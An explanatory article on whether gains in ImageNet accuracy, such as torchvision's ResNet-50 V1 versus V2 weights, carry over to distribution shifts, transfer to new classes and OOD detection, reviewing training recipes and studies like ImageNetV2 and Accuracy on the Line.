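# Does higher ImageNet accuracy carry over to new data? Accuracy on the line and torchvision's V1 and V2 weights

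## ImageNet models, training recipes and three meanings of out-of-distribution

Torchvision is the image library of PyTorch, an open-source framework for building neural networks. It distributes trained image classifiers along with their code, so users can download a working classifier instead of spending days of computing time training one. For ResNet-50, a well-studied network with about 25.6 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, it offers two sets of parameter values, V1 and the newer V2. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation page lists their scores on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for such networks. ResNet-50 names the right object in 76.13% of the test photographs with V1 and in 80.858% with V2, a difference of 2,364 photographs out of 50,000. The network has the same size and does the same amount of arithmetic per picture in both cases, but PyTorch's developers trained it differently.

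Torchvision's default weights are V2, which PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* labels the best available, meaning best on ImageNet. Many people who download the network want to use it on other data, such as pictures from a factory camera or species that ImageNet does not contain, and they have to decide whether a 4.7-point gain on ImageNet makes the newer weights better for them too. They may be, since surveys of many classifiers found that ImageNet accuracy closely predicts accuracy on several other collections of the same kinds of object. But "other data" covers at least three quite different tasks, and that finding concerns only one of them.

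### ImageNet and the parts of a classifier

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect photographs for most English nouns, but researchers usually use the name for a smaller set of 1,000 classes that the organisers of a yearly competition chose. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers entered each class name, in several languages, into image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each picture showed the object. Since 2012 the set has consisted of 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Because 120 of the classes are dog breeds, a good score depends partly on telling similar breeds apart.

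The organisers withhold the labels of the test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) notes that most papers develop and test their models on the validation set. Validation accuracy is therefore the usual stand-in for in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out pictures drawn in the same way as the training pictures. The percentages above are top-1 accuracies, meaning the share of pictures for which the network's first choice matches the label.

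ResNet-50 reaches its answer in two stages, which PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* shows plainly. A long stack of layers, the feature extractor, turns the picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. These are the penultimate features, f. A single linear layer then turns them into 1,000 scores, one per class:

v = W f + b

The scores v are the logits, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The last layer holds about 2 million of the 25.6 million parameters, so over nine tenths of the parameters are used to compute the features.

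The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. If the first class is the true one, the loss here is 0.14.

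A checkpoint is a file that holds a model's parameter values at some point in training, usually the end. The V1 and V2 files for ResNet-50 form a checkpoint pair, which means they have the same architecture and training images but different training recipes. They also come with different instructions for preparing a picture. The user first resizes the picture's shorter side to 256 pixels for V1 or 232 for V2, then crops a central square of 224 by 224 pixels, so the V2 crop includes somewhat more of the scene.

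Despite the similar names, torchvision's V2 weights, which are a trained network, have no connection with ImageNetV2, a test set of 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. One can test V1 weights on ImageNetV2 too. Some architectures also have version numbers. In the torchvision name MobileNet_V2_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V2, the first "V2" refers to the network's design and the second to the weights.

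### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers use the phrase "out-of-distribution (OOD) performance" for tests that have little in common beyond the unfamiliar pictures.

In a same-class shift, the classes stay the same but the images change. The new test set may contain new photographs, sketches, or corrupted copies of the original photographs. ImageNet-C is of the last kind. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes it as applying 19 synthetic corruptions to the validation images at increasing severity. Because the classes are unchanged, the network can use its existing last layer, and the metric is ordinary accuracy. The line between in-distribution tests and same-class shifts is partly a matter of convention. The same paper counts ImageNetV2 as an in-distribution test because its collectors imitated the original procedure. But those collectors,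 Recht and colleagues, found it very hard to match the original distribution, so it makes more sense to treat ImageNetV2 as a mild same-class shift.

Transfer to new classes changes the task itself. Suppose a botanist wants to sort photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The network has no output for most of them, so its last layer is useless, but its 2,048 features may still carry information about petals, colours and textures. The least compute-intensive way to find out is a linear probe. The botanist freezes the feature extractor, computes the features of every training photograph, and trains only a new linear layer on them, with 208,998 parameters in this case. The metric is accuracy on held-out flower photographs. Fine-tuning also starts from the checkpoint and needs a new last layer, but it adjusts the rest of the network too. A probe therefore tests the features as they are, while fine-tuning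 tests how good a starting point they are. With enough new data, fine-tuning can repair features that do badly under a probe. "Transfer" will always mean this reuse of a network for other classes, not the broader idea that a gain on one test set shows up on another.

OOD detection doesn't require naming a class. None of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 classes is right for a chest X-ray, so the useful response is to flag the picture as unknown. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Xiong, Xu and Yao, defines OOD pictures as those from classes that were absent in training. In its definition, a score function assigns each picture a number, and pictures that score below a threshold count as OOD. A simple score is the largest logit.

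The usual metric for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ID picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD picture. Suppose three ID pictures score 9, 7 and 4, and two OOD pictures score 6 and 3. The ID picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all but 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on whether the network classified the ID pictures correctly, so a point of AUROC isn't comparable to a point of accuracy.

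Papers use these terms inconsistently. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) call transfer to new classes "class-level OOD generalization". They write that OOD detection typically deals with shifts that leave the set of classes unchanged, but Xiong and colleagues define it the opposite way. A reader therefore has to check which test produced a figure for "OOD performance".

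This matters because a network can do well on one of the tests and badly on another. For example, adding a constant to all 1,000 of a network's logits, with a different constant for each picture, changes neither the ranking of the classes nor the softmax probabilities, so accuracy on any images of ImageNet's classes, shifted or not, stays the same. But the largest logit changes by that constant, so its AUROC as a score could in principle take any value, depending on the constants. Features can differ in a similar way. An extractor that discards the number of petals loses no accuracy on a task where no class depends on petals, but may do much worse on the botanist's flowers. Neither difference shows up in ImageNet accuracy, and experiments are needed to find out whether real training recipes cause them.

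### What goes into a training recipe

A training recipe is everything about training except the architecture and the dataset, including how long the model trains, which loss it minimizes and how the images are processed beforehand. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the V2 recipe, which combines most of the ingredients below.

**Label smoothing** changes the targets. In ordinary training the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Softmax never quite reaches 1, so the loss always falls a little further if the true logit pulls further away from the others. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, argued that this makes a network overconfident, and proposed to take a share ε of the probability away from the true class and spread it evenly over all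 K classes:

target for the true class = 1 − ε + ε/K  
target for every other class = ε/K

With 1,000 classes and a strength ε of 0.1, the target vector has 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the other 999. The loss is now lowest at a finite gap, when the true logit exceeds each of the others by the logarithm of 9,001, or about 9.1. In the three-class example, if the true logit rises from 4 to 10 while the others stay at 2 and 0, the ordinary loss drops from 0.14 to almost nothing, but the smoothed loss rises from 0.34 to 0.60.

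**Augmentation** alters the training pictures at random, so that the network is rarely trained on exactly the same picture twice. Random crops and mirror images have long been standard. **AutoAugment** (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) replaced hand-picked alterations with a search. A controller network proposes policies, a small classifier trains under each one, and the controller uses the classifier's validation accuracy to judge the policy. The final policy has 25 sub-policies, and the program picks one at random for each training picture. Each sub-policy consists of two operations, each with its own probability and strength. For example, one found for pictures of house numbers slants the image with probability 0.9, at strength 7 out of 10, and then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. Of the pictures it is applied to, 72% would undergo both changes and 2% neither. Cubuk and colleagues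 put the search at 15,000 GPU hours for ImageNet.

**TrivialAugment** (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removes the search. For each picture, it draws one operation at random from a fixed list and a strength at random from 0 to 30, then applies the operation at that strength. The only things left to tune are the list of operations and the range of strengths.

**Random erasing** blots out part of a picture, so that the network has to classify it from the rest. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that leaves a picture unchanged with some probability and otherwise chooses a rectangle. In most of its experiments, the rectangle covers between 2% and 40% of the area. The program tries positions until the rectangle fits inside the picture, then fills it with random pixel values. On a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a square covering a tenth of the area is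 about 71 pixels wide. Xiong and colleagues describe the torchvision variant as filling the rectangle with zeros.

None of these alterations touches the label. **Mixup** does, because it blends two training pictures and their targets in the same proportion:

new picture = (1 − λ) × first picture + λ × second picture  
new target = (1 − λ) × first target + λ × second target

With λ at 0.3, mixup blends a whippet picture and a goldfish picture into a double exposure with a target of 0.7 whippet and 0.3 goldfish. **CutMix** produces the same target by pasting a rectangle from the goldfish picture over 30% of the whippet picture, so every pixel comes from one photograph or the other. Both methods draw a new λ each time from a Beta distribution with a setting α. At α = 1 all proportions are equally likely, while at α = 0.2 most draws lie close to 0 or 1, so most blends are faint. Both methods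 can also be combined with label smoothing, which at strength 0.1 changes the target to 0.6301 whippet, 0.2701 goldfish and 0.0001 for each other class. Xiong and colleagues classify label smoothing and mixup as label-based augmentation because both alter the target, whereas methods such as random erasing change only the picture.

**Weight decay** adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which pulls each parameter towards zero. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η and decay c, each step first multiplies a parameter by 1 − ηc and then applies the correction from the data. With η at 0.1 and c at 0.0001, the factor is 0.99999. Over 100,000 steps, this would shrink a parameter to 37% of its starting value without the corrections from the data.

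**Weight averaging**, in the form of an exponential moving average (EMA), leaves training itself alone. The program keeps a second copy of the parameters and updates it every so often:

average = d × old average + (1 − d) × current parameters

With d at 0.99, the average mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates, and the noise from individual training steps largely cancels out. The developer then releases the averaged copy, whose values may not match those at any step of training.

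## Accuracy on the line: surveys of many models

The surveys began because researchers had tuned architectures and recipes against the same test pictures for years, and some of the apparent progress might have come from fitting the quirks of those pictures. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) first checked this on CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. They collected a new test set as close to the old one as they could make it, and a broad range of deep networks lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy on it. The newer, more accurate networks lost less, even though the most tuning had gone into them.

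### A second test set for ImageNet

To build ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues returned to Flickr and considered only pictures from about the same years as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 candidates for a class and selected the ones that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it. The team also included at least six pictures from the original validation set in each grid, which gave them selection frequencies for that set under the same conditions. For the main version of ImageNetV2, they drew ten pictures per class so that the frequencies matched those of the originals, then removed mislabelled pictures by hand.

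The models lost roughly 11 to 14 points. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance explains a difference of about one point. But the ranking barely moved. ResNet-152 came 21st on both test sets and AlexNet 64th on both, while the best model on the old set came third on the new one. A straight line summarised the relation well:

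ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2 points

Each extra point of accuracy on the old validation set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If the field had been overfitting to the old set, later models should have kept improving on it and stalled on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, since the slope would be the same if overfitting had lowered every model's accuracy on the new set by the same amount. They think it more likely that the new pictures are slightly harder.

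They tested that idea with two more versions from the same pool of candidates. When they accepted any picture with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank to 3.2 points. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures per class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Average accuracy therefore varied by 14 points across the three versions, depending on how the team picked among correctly labelled photographs from one website. Selection frequency can't be the whole explanation, because it averages 0.73 in the main version and 0.71 in the original validation set, which should make the main version easier. All three versions still gave a good linear fit. Small decisions about the test set greatly affected the level of accuracy on new pictures but hardly changed the order of the models, which is mostly what someone needs when choosing between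 two checkpoints.

### Effective robustness

If ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted pictures this well, a better score on the shifted pictures is weak evidence that a method has made a network more robust. The network may simply be better at ImageNet. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two by measuring each model against the line. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and defined the effective robustness ρ of a model f as

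ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test set, and β(x) is the acc₂ that the line predicts for a model whose acc₁ is x. They fitted the line only to standard models, which were trained without extra data or a special robustness method.

The most accurate model in their collection, a Google network called EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so the model's effective robustness is 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points. Google trained the model on an additional 300 million pictures.

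A method with a positive ρ isn't necessarily useful, because it may lower both accuracies and still leave the network above the line. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network without the method. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, networks hardened against adversarial examples (pictures with tiny, deliberately misleading changes) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so the ordinary networks were more accurate on this test on average.

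The line fitted some shifts better than others. R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses and scenes. It was 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. The results on ImageNet-A followed a bent curve instead. ImageNet-A includes only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance. Among stronger models, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. A network similar to the one used for the filtering is at a disadvantage on ImageNet-A, which matters for any comparison between ResNet-50 checkpoints.

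Most robustness methods did little to improve robustness on natural photographs. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on artificially corrupted pictures correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. One ResNet-50 was trained with DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by running them through a damaged image-processing network, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture. Its effective robustness was −0.1 points on ImageNetV2 but 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Effective robustness therefore depends on both the model and the shift, and augmentation can raise it substantially when the shift changes the style of the pictures.

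### Thousands of models and the probit scale

These results concerned ImageNet and closely related datasets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far the pattern extends and named it. They trained more than 3,000 models and, counting intermediate checkpoints, ran about 100,000 evaluations. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and self-supervised networks, as well as much older methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression on raw pixels.

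They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the other, after passing both through the probit transform. This is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, Φ⁻¹. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The scale stretches out towards the ends, so the step from 50% to 60% covers 0.25 units and the step from 89% to 99% covers 1.10. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so in plain percentages a straight trend can hold only over a limited range. The probit scale has no such ceiling. On ImageNetV2 it raises R² from 0.98 to 1.00 after rounding, and the benefit is easiest to see when the models range from very poor to very good. The line then has the form

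Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

The table shows how well such lines fit. The slopes a and intercepts b come from *Agreement-on-the-Line*, in which Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) refitted the lines with neural networks from the same collection for most shifts and 50 other networks for ImageNetV2.

| Shifted test set | What changes | Models | R² (Miller and colleagues) | Slope a, intercept b (Baek and colleagues) |
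|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs | 219 | 0.996 | 0.946, −0.309 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | new photographs | 1,060 | 0.995 | 0.842, −0.216 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | new photographs, other annotators | 1,060 | 0.997 | 0.768, −0.287 |
| CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 classes, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 | – |
| STL-10 | nine CIFAR-10 classes, pictures from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 | – |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 | 0.834, −0.228 |
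| CIFAR-10-C, brightness | artificial brightening | 519 | 0.940 | – |
| YCB-Objects | background textures in rendered scenes | 39 | 0.975 | – |
| FMoW-WILDS | later years and worst region, satellite pictures | 162 | 0.984 | 0.952, −0.163 |

In YCB-Objects, the network estimates an object's position and orientation instead of classifying it. FMoW-WILDS comes from WILDS, a collection of shifts that arise in real applications. Its training images date from 2002 to 2013 and its shifted test images from 2016 to 2018. A model's score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst, generally Africa.

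Torchvision's V1 weights for ResNet-50 score 76.13% on ImageNet, which is 0.711 on the probit scale. Multiplying by the probit line's slope, 0.946, and subtracting 0.309 gives 0.363, a predicted accuracy of 64.2% on ImageNetV2. For the V2 weights, which score 80.858%, the same calculation predicts 69.7%. Recht and colleagues' line in plain percentages gives nearly the same answers, 64.3% and 69.6%. So for two typical models with these ImageNet scores, the probit line predicts a gain of 5.6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 4.7 points on ImageNet. The predicted gain is larger even though the slope is below 1, because accuracies of 64% to 70% lie nearer the middle of the probit scale, where one unit covers more percentage points.

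Models further up the line still lose accuracy under the shift. The predicted drop is 12.0 points at V1's accuracy, 11.1 at V2's, and 5.6 for a model with 95% on ImageNet. A slope above 1 doesn't guarantee that the gap will close at an achievable accuracy. Recht and colleagues' plain line has a slope of 1.11, but the two accuracies would be equal only at 184%, which is impossible.

R² values this close to 1 can also make readers too confident about small differences. They are high partly because the models differ so much in accuracy. A line through points between 20% and 85% can fit almost perfectly and still miss individual models by a percentage point. In Taori and colleagues' list, the standard models range from about 0.9 points below the ImageNetV2 line to 1.0 above it. Four of them are ResNet-50s with ordinary training, and although their ImageNet accuracies are all between 75.7% and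 76.1%, their effective robustness ranges from −0.8 to +0.3 points. Some of that scatter is chance. It is much smaller than a predicted gain of 5.6 points, but large enough to obscure the effect of a recipe change worth half a point on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues also directly varied the depth, learning rate, momentum and weight decay of ResNets, tested a network after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained on random subsets as small as 1,000 of the 50,000 images. These changes moved models along the CIFAR-10.2 line but not off it (R² = 0.99). This is the most direct evidence in the survey that parts of a training recipe don't change the line. It covers weight decay and training length, but not label smoothing, mixup or CutMix.

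### Shifts without a line

The clearest exception in the survey is Camelyon17-WILDS, where models predict whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the shifted test patches from a fourth, whose staining and imaging differ. The linear fit between ID accuracy and accuracy at the fourth hospital had an R² of 0.40. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the fourth hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, so ID accuracy was almost no help in choosing between good models for that hospital.

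Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, but R² was still only 0.39, so luck in training didn't explain the weak fit. Starting from ImageNet weights made the fit worse (R² = 0.05). Adding random colour changes that imitated the differences between hospitals raised R² to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over runs. It also raised accuracy at the new hospital. But nearly all of these models had high ID accuracy, so the fit may not hold for weaker ones.

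The weak correlation may be partly due to the test set. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, so they contain much less independent information than their number suggests. To imitate this, the team built test sets of 10,000 pictures by repeatedly altering a small number of CIFAR pictures. R² was 0.94 with many distinct originals but fell to 0.66 with very few. The range of 50% to 95% is still a concern, since a real hospital may supply an equally narrow set of slides.

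CIFAR-10-C contained exceptions too. Fog gave a close linear fit, but Gaussian noise, which disturbs each pixel independently, gave an R² of only 0.44. When the team replaced it with noise whose pixels were correlated in the same way as those of real CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. They had predicted this from a simplified mathematical model of the shift. The same kinds of corruption generally gave more linear trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the team did not establish why.

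In iWildCam-WILDS, a network identifies the animal in a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera, and the shifted test uses cameras that weren't in the training data. R² was 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for networks trained from scratch, with a different line for each group. Weight decay also shifted the line for the pretrained networks, which it didn't do on CIFAR-10, but the best networks on both tests used no weight decay.

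The trend was much weaker in an earlier version of this dataset, which split each camera's pictures at random between training and ID testing. Cameras take pictures in bursts, so near-copies of training pictures ended up in the ID test. Networks that started from ImageNet weights had similarly high ID scores, but their scores on new cameras varied widely. An ID test that rewards memorising can therefore hide differences in how well networks perform on new data.

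### Models above the line

The most prominent networks above the ImageNet lines are the CLIP models. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, without using ImageNet's labels. They classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Miller and colleagues tested two of them. Both scored around 60% on ImageNet and lay clearly above the line on every natural ImageNet shift in the survey.

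The amount of extra training data alone doesn't explain much of the difference in effective robustness between models. Taori and colleagues list a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes with an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures with about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google pictures had −0.2. When they cut the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, or reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to 125, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. More varied data explains these results better than more data of the same kind does. The evidence is indirect, though, because the large datasets also differed in their labels and in the networks trained on them.

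How well the extra data matches the shift also seems to matter. A linear probe on CLIP's features was above the line on CIFAR-10 but did not deviate significantly from it on satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that this is because the web has many pictures of cats and trucks but few satellite images.

How a network uses its pretraining also matters. When the team tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without further training, restricting their predictions to the matching classes, the networks followed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, such networks returned to the ordinary line. Plausibly, training on a dataset teaches a network patterns that help only on that dataset. A network without that training would lack this advantage on the original test set, so its accuracy would drop less on a new one. This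 would also partly explain CLIP's position, since ImageNet isn't "in-distribution" for CLIP in the usual sense.

A model can also move above the line by getting worse. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the 75.7% that the line predicts on CIFAR-10.2. If it is changed to answer at random half the time, its accuracies fall to 50% and 42.9%. The line predicts only 38.7% for a model with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the network is now about 4 points above the line and has gained that much effective robustness. A comparison of recipes therefore needs both raw accuracies as well as the distance from the line.

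### Predicting accuracy without labels

Checking whether accuracy follows a line under a shift normally requires labelled pictures from the new source, and anyone who has enough of those can simply test the candidate models on them. Baek and colleagues found a way to check without those labels, using the agreement between pairs of neural networks, which is the share of pictures on which both give the same answer, right or wrong. Where accuracy on the shifted pictures followed a line when plotted against ID accuracy, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. On ImageNetV2 the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, compared with 0.946 and −0.309 for accuracy. Where accuracy followed no clear line, as on Camelyon17, neither did agreement. Nobody had predicted that the slopes would match, and they matched only for neural networks, not for methods such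 as random forests.

A user can therefore run several networks on unlabelled pictures, check that their agreements fall on a line, and apply that line to each network's ID accuracy. For the two torchvision checkpoints, this predicts 66.2% and 71.7% on ImageNetV2, about 2 points higher than the accuracy line predicts, with the same gain of 5.6 points. A refined version of the method also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new pictures. Its average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 on the satellite pictures, 2.1 on ImageNetV2, and about 5 on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. On ImageNetV2, a rival method based on the networks' confidence did better, with an error of 1.1 points. The agreement method is accurate enough to detect a large drop, but an error of 1 or 2 points is as large as the difference between many pairs of recipes.

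### The limits of comparing finished models

Apart from the controlled variations on CIFAR-10 and a few other datasets, these surveys are observational. The ImageNet models came mostly from public releases, and the better ones tended to differ from the weaker ones in several ways at once, including architecture, size and training recipe. The line describes how accuracy on new data usually changes with ImageNet accuracy among those models. It doesn't follow that every way of raising the ImageNet score has the same effect on new data.

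Taori and colleagues' list allows a rough check because it includes ResNet-50s trained with different kinds of augmentation. One kind, Cutout, blanks out a square of the picture, much like random erasing. The last column of the table below shows average accuracy over many artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow.

| ResNet-50 trained with | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
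|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary recipe | 76.13% | −0.77 | 41.59% |
| cutout | 77.07% | −0.65 | 43.81% |
| mixup | 77.47% | −0.54 | 48.20% |
| AugMix | 77.54% | −0.53 | 50.78% |
| CutMix | 78.60% | −1.10 | 44.70% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82% | −0.08 | 58.29% |

On ImageNetV2, the six networks differ in effective robustness by no more than about a point. CutMix gains 2.5 points on ImageNet and roughly 2.5 on the new photographs, only slightly less than expected from the line. The networks rank differently on corrupted pictures. CutMix has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the six but scores 3.5 points below mixup, and the network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy does best by a wide margin.

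Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, because the weights come from several research groups and two rows may also differ in other ways. Every test that these surveys use to place a model on a line keeps the original task, so the lines don't cover transfer to new classes or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

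## Datasets where higher accuracy does not carry over

ImageNet accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on new data when the classes change as well as the images. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on six new tasks. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 56.5% (AlexNet) to 83.4%. Earlier studies of transfer had mostly used images from the web, as ImageNet does. Fang and colleagues wanted images collected for a practical purpose, so they chose four popular Kaggle competitions and added wildlife-camera and satellite images. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and schedule to get the best performance from each network.

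Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, the line of score against ImageNet accuracy was almost flat on four of the six new tasks. Scores on the new tasks seemed to rise steadily across all 19 networks, but much of that rise came from the oldest and weakest ones.

| Dataset | Task | Training pictures | Metric | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | 28 protein patterns in cells | 22,582 | macro F1 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
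| Caltech Camera Traps-20 | 15 kinds of animal | 14,071 | accuracy | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | skin cancer or not | 46,372 | AUROC | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | five conditions of a leaf | 17,118 | accuracy | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS 2019 | five grades of diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | weighted kappa | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT | ten kinds of land use | 21,600 | accuracy | 0.00 | 0.05 |

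The slope is the number of points gained on the new task per point of ImageNet accuracy, with every metric rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the clinicians' grades and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Macro F1 is the average across classes of a score that penalises both false alarms and misses.

The two exceptions are the protein pictures and the camera traps. Torchvision's two ResNet-50 checkpoints are 4.7 points apart on ImageNet. For a gap of that size, these slopes predict a difference of 1.4 points on the protein pictures, 0.5 on the camera traps and at most about a quarter of a point on the other four datasets. The predicted difference on ImageNetV2 was 5.6 points. The correlations are low, so individual networks scatter widely around the lines. The slopes also describe differences between architectures, so a new training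 recipe for one architecture could do better or worse than predicted.

The flat line on EuroSAT may only mean that the task is easy, since accuracies ran from roughly 98% to 99% and every decent network was close to the limit. That doesn't explain the eye-disease task, where networks still had room to improve. The winning Kaggle entry reached a kappa of 0.936 on the competition's hidden test pictures. Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with larger pictures, extra data and stronger augmentation, and it reached 0.896. The deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890 with the same additions. Stronger colour and geometric augmentation alone raised kappa by about 0.03, so changes to the fine-tuning recipe helped more than a network with a better ImageNet score did.

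The source of the pictures may matter. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that better ImageNet networks consistently did better on 12 other datasets, and Fang and colleagues traced all 12 to the web. Better ImageNet networks also did better on camera-trap pictures, which don't come from the web, probably because ImageNet has so many animal classes. It also matters whether the ImageNet weights are reused or only the architecture. Fang and colleagues cite Tuggener and colleagues' survey of 500 convolutional architectures, in which ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on new data for networks trained from scratch on that data, but a better one for networks that started from ImageNet weights.

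### Spurious correlations

Under a same-class shift, a model with higher ID accuracy can do worse on the new data. One cause is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, so the model learned to detect the tube.

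Some invented numbers show how this affects accuracy. Suppose half of the X-rays at every hospital show a collapsed lung, and a network that examines the lung itself is right 85% of the time anywhere. At the training hospital, the rule "tube means collapsed lung" is right 90% of the time. At a clinic that takes X-rays before any treatment, nobody has a tube, so the rule calls every lung healthy and is right only 50% of the time. Networks that follow the tube on different shares of the X-rays, and the lung on the rest, would then score as follows:

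| Share of X-rays where the network follows the tube | Training hospital | Clinic without tubes | Hospital where the tube rule is 88% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% | 85.0% |
| 40% | 87% | 71% | 86.2% |
| 80% | 89% | 57% | 87.4% |

At the clinic, accuracy falls by seven points for each point gained at the training hospital. At the last hospital, which also X-rays many treated patients, relying on the tube still helps, and accuracy rises linearly with accuracy at the training hospital. A rising line therefore doesn't prove that the networks ignore the tube, because the tube may still be informative in the test set.

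*Accuracy on the wrong line* reports that noisy data and irrelevant features can together cause a falling line, even without shortcuts like this.

### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked for such trade-offs on a large scale. They fine-tuned nine architectures with ImageNet weights on each of 36 datasets, using 24 combinations of augmentation, learning rate, training length and fine-tuning method. That makes up to 7,776 networks, not counting further runs on small samples of the data. They then tested the networks on other datasets with the same classes, which gave 172 pairs of an in-distribution (ID) dataset and a shifted one. They measured ID accuracy on held-out pictures from the fine-tuning dataset, so the study doesn't directly test whether ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy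 on shifted data.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the four patterns that Wenzel and colleagues found. Accuracy on clip art and accuracy on sketches rose together, as in the earlier surveys. Networks fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs formed a vertical line, because they had nearly the same high accuracy on sketches but differed widely on photographs. The line for infographics and quick doodles was horizontal and low, because every network had low accuracy on the doodles. Accuracy on images from two wildlife cameras at different locations showed no clear trend.

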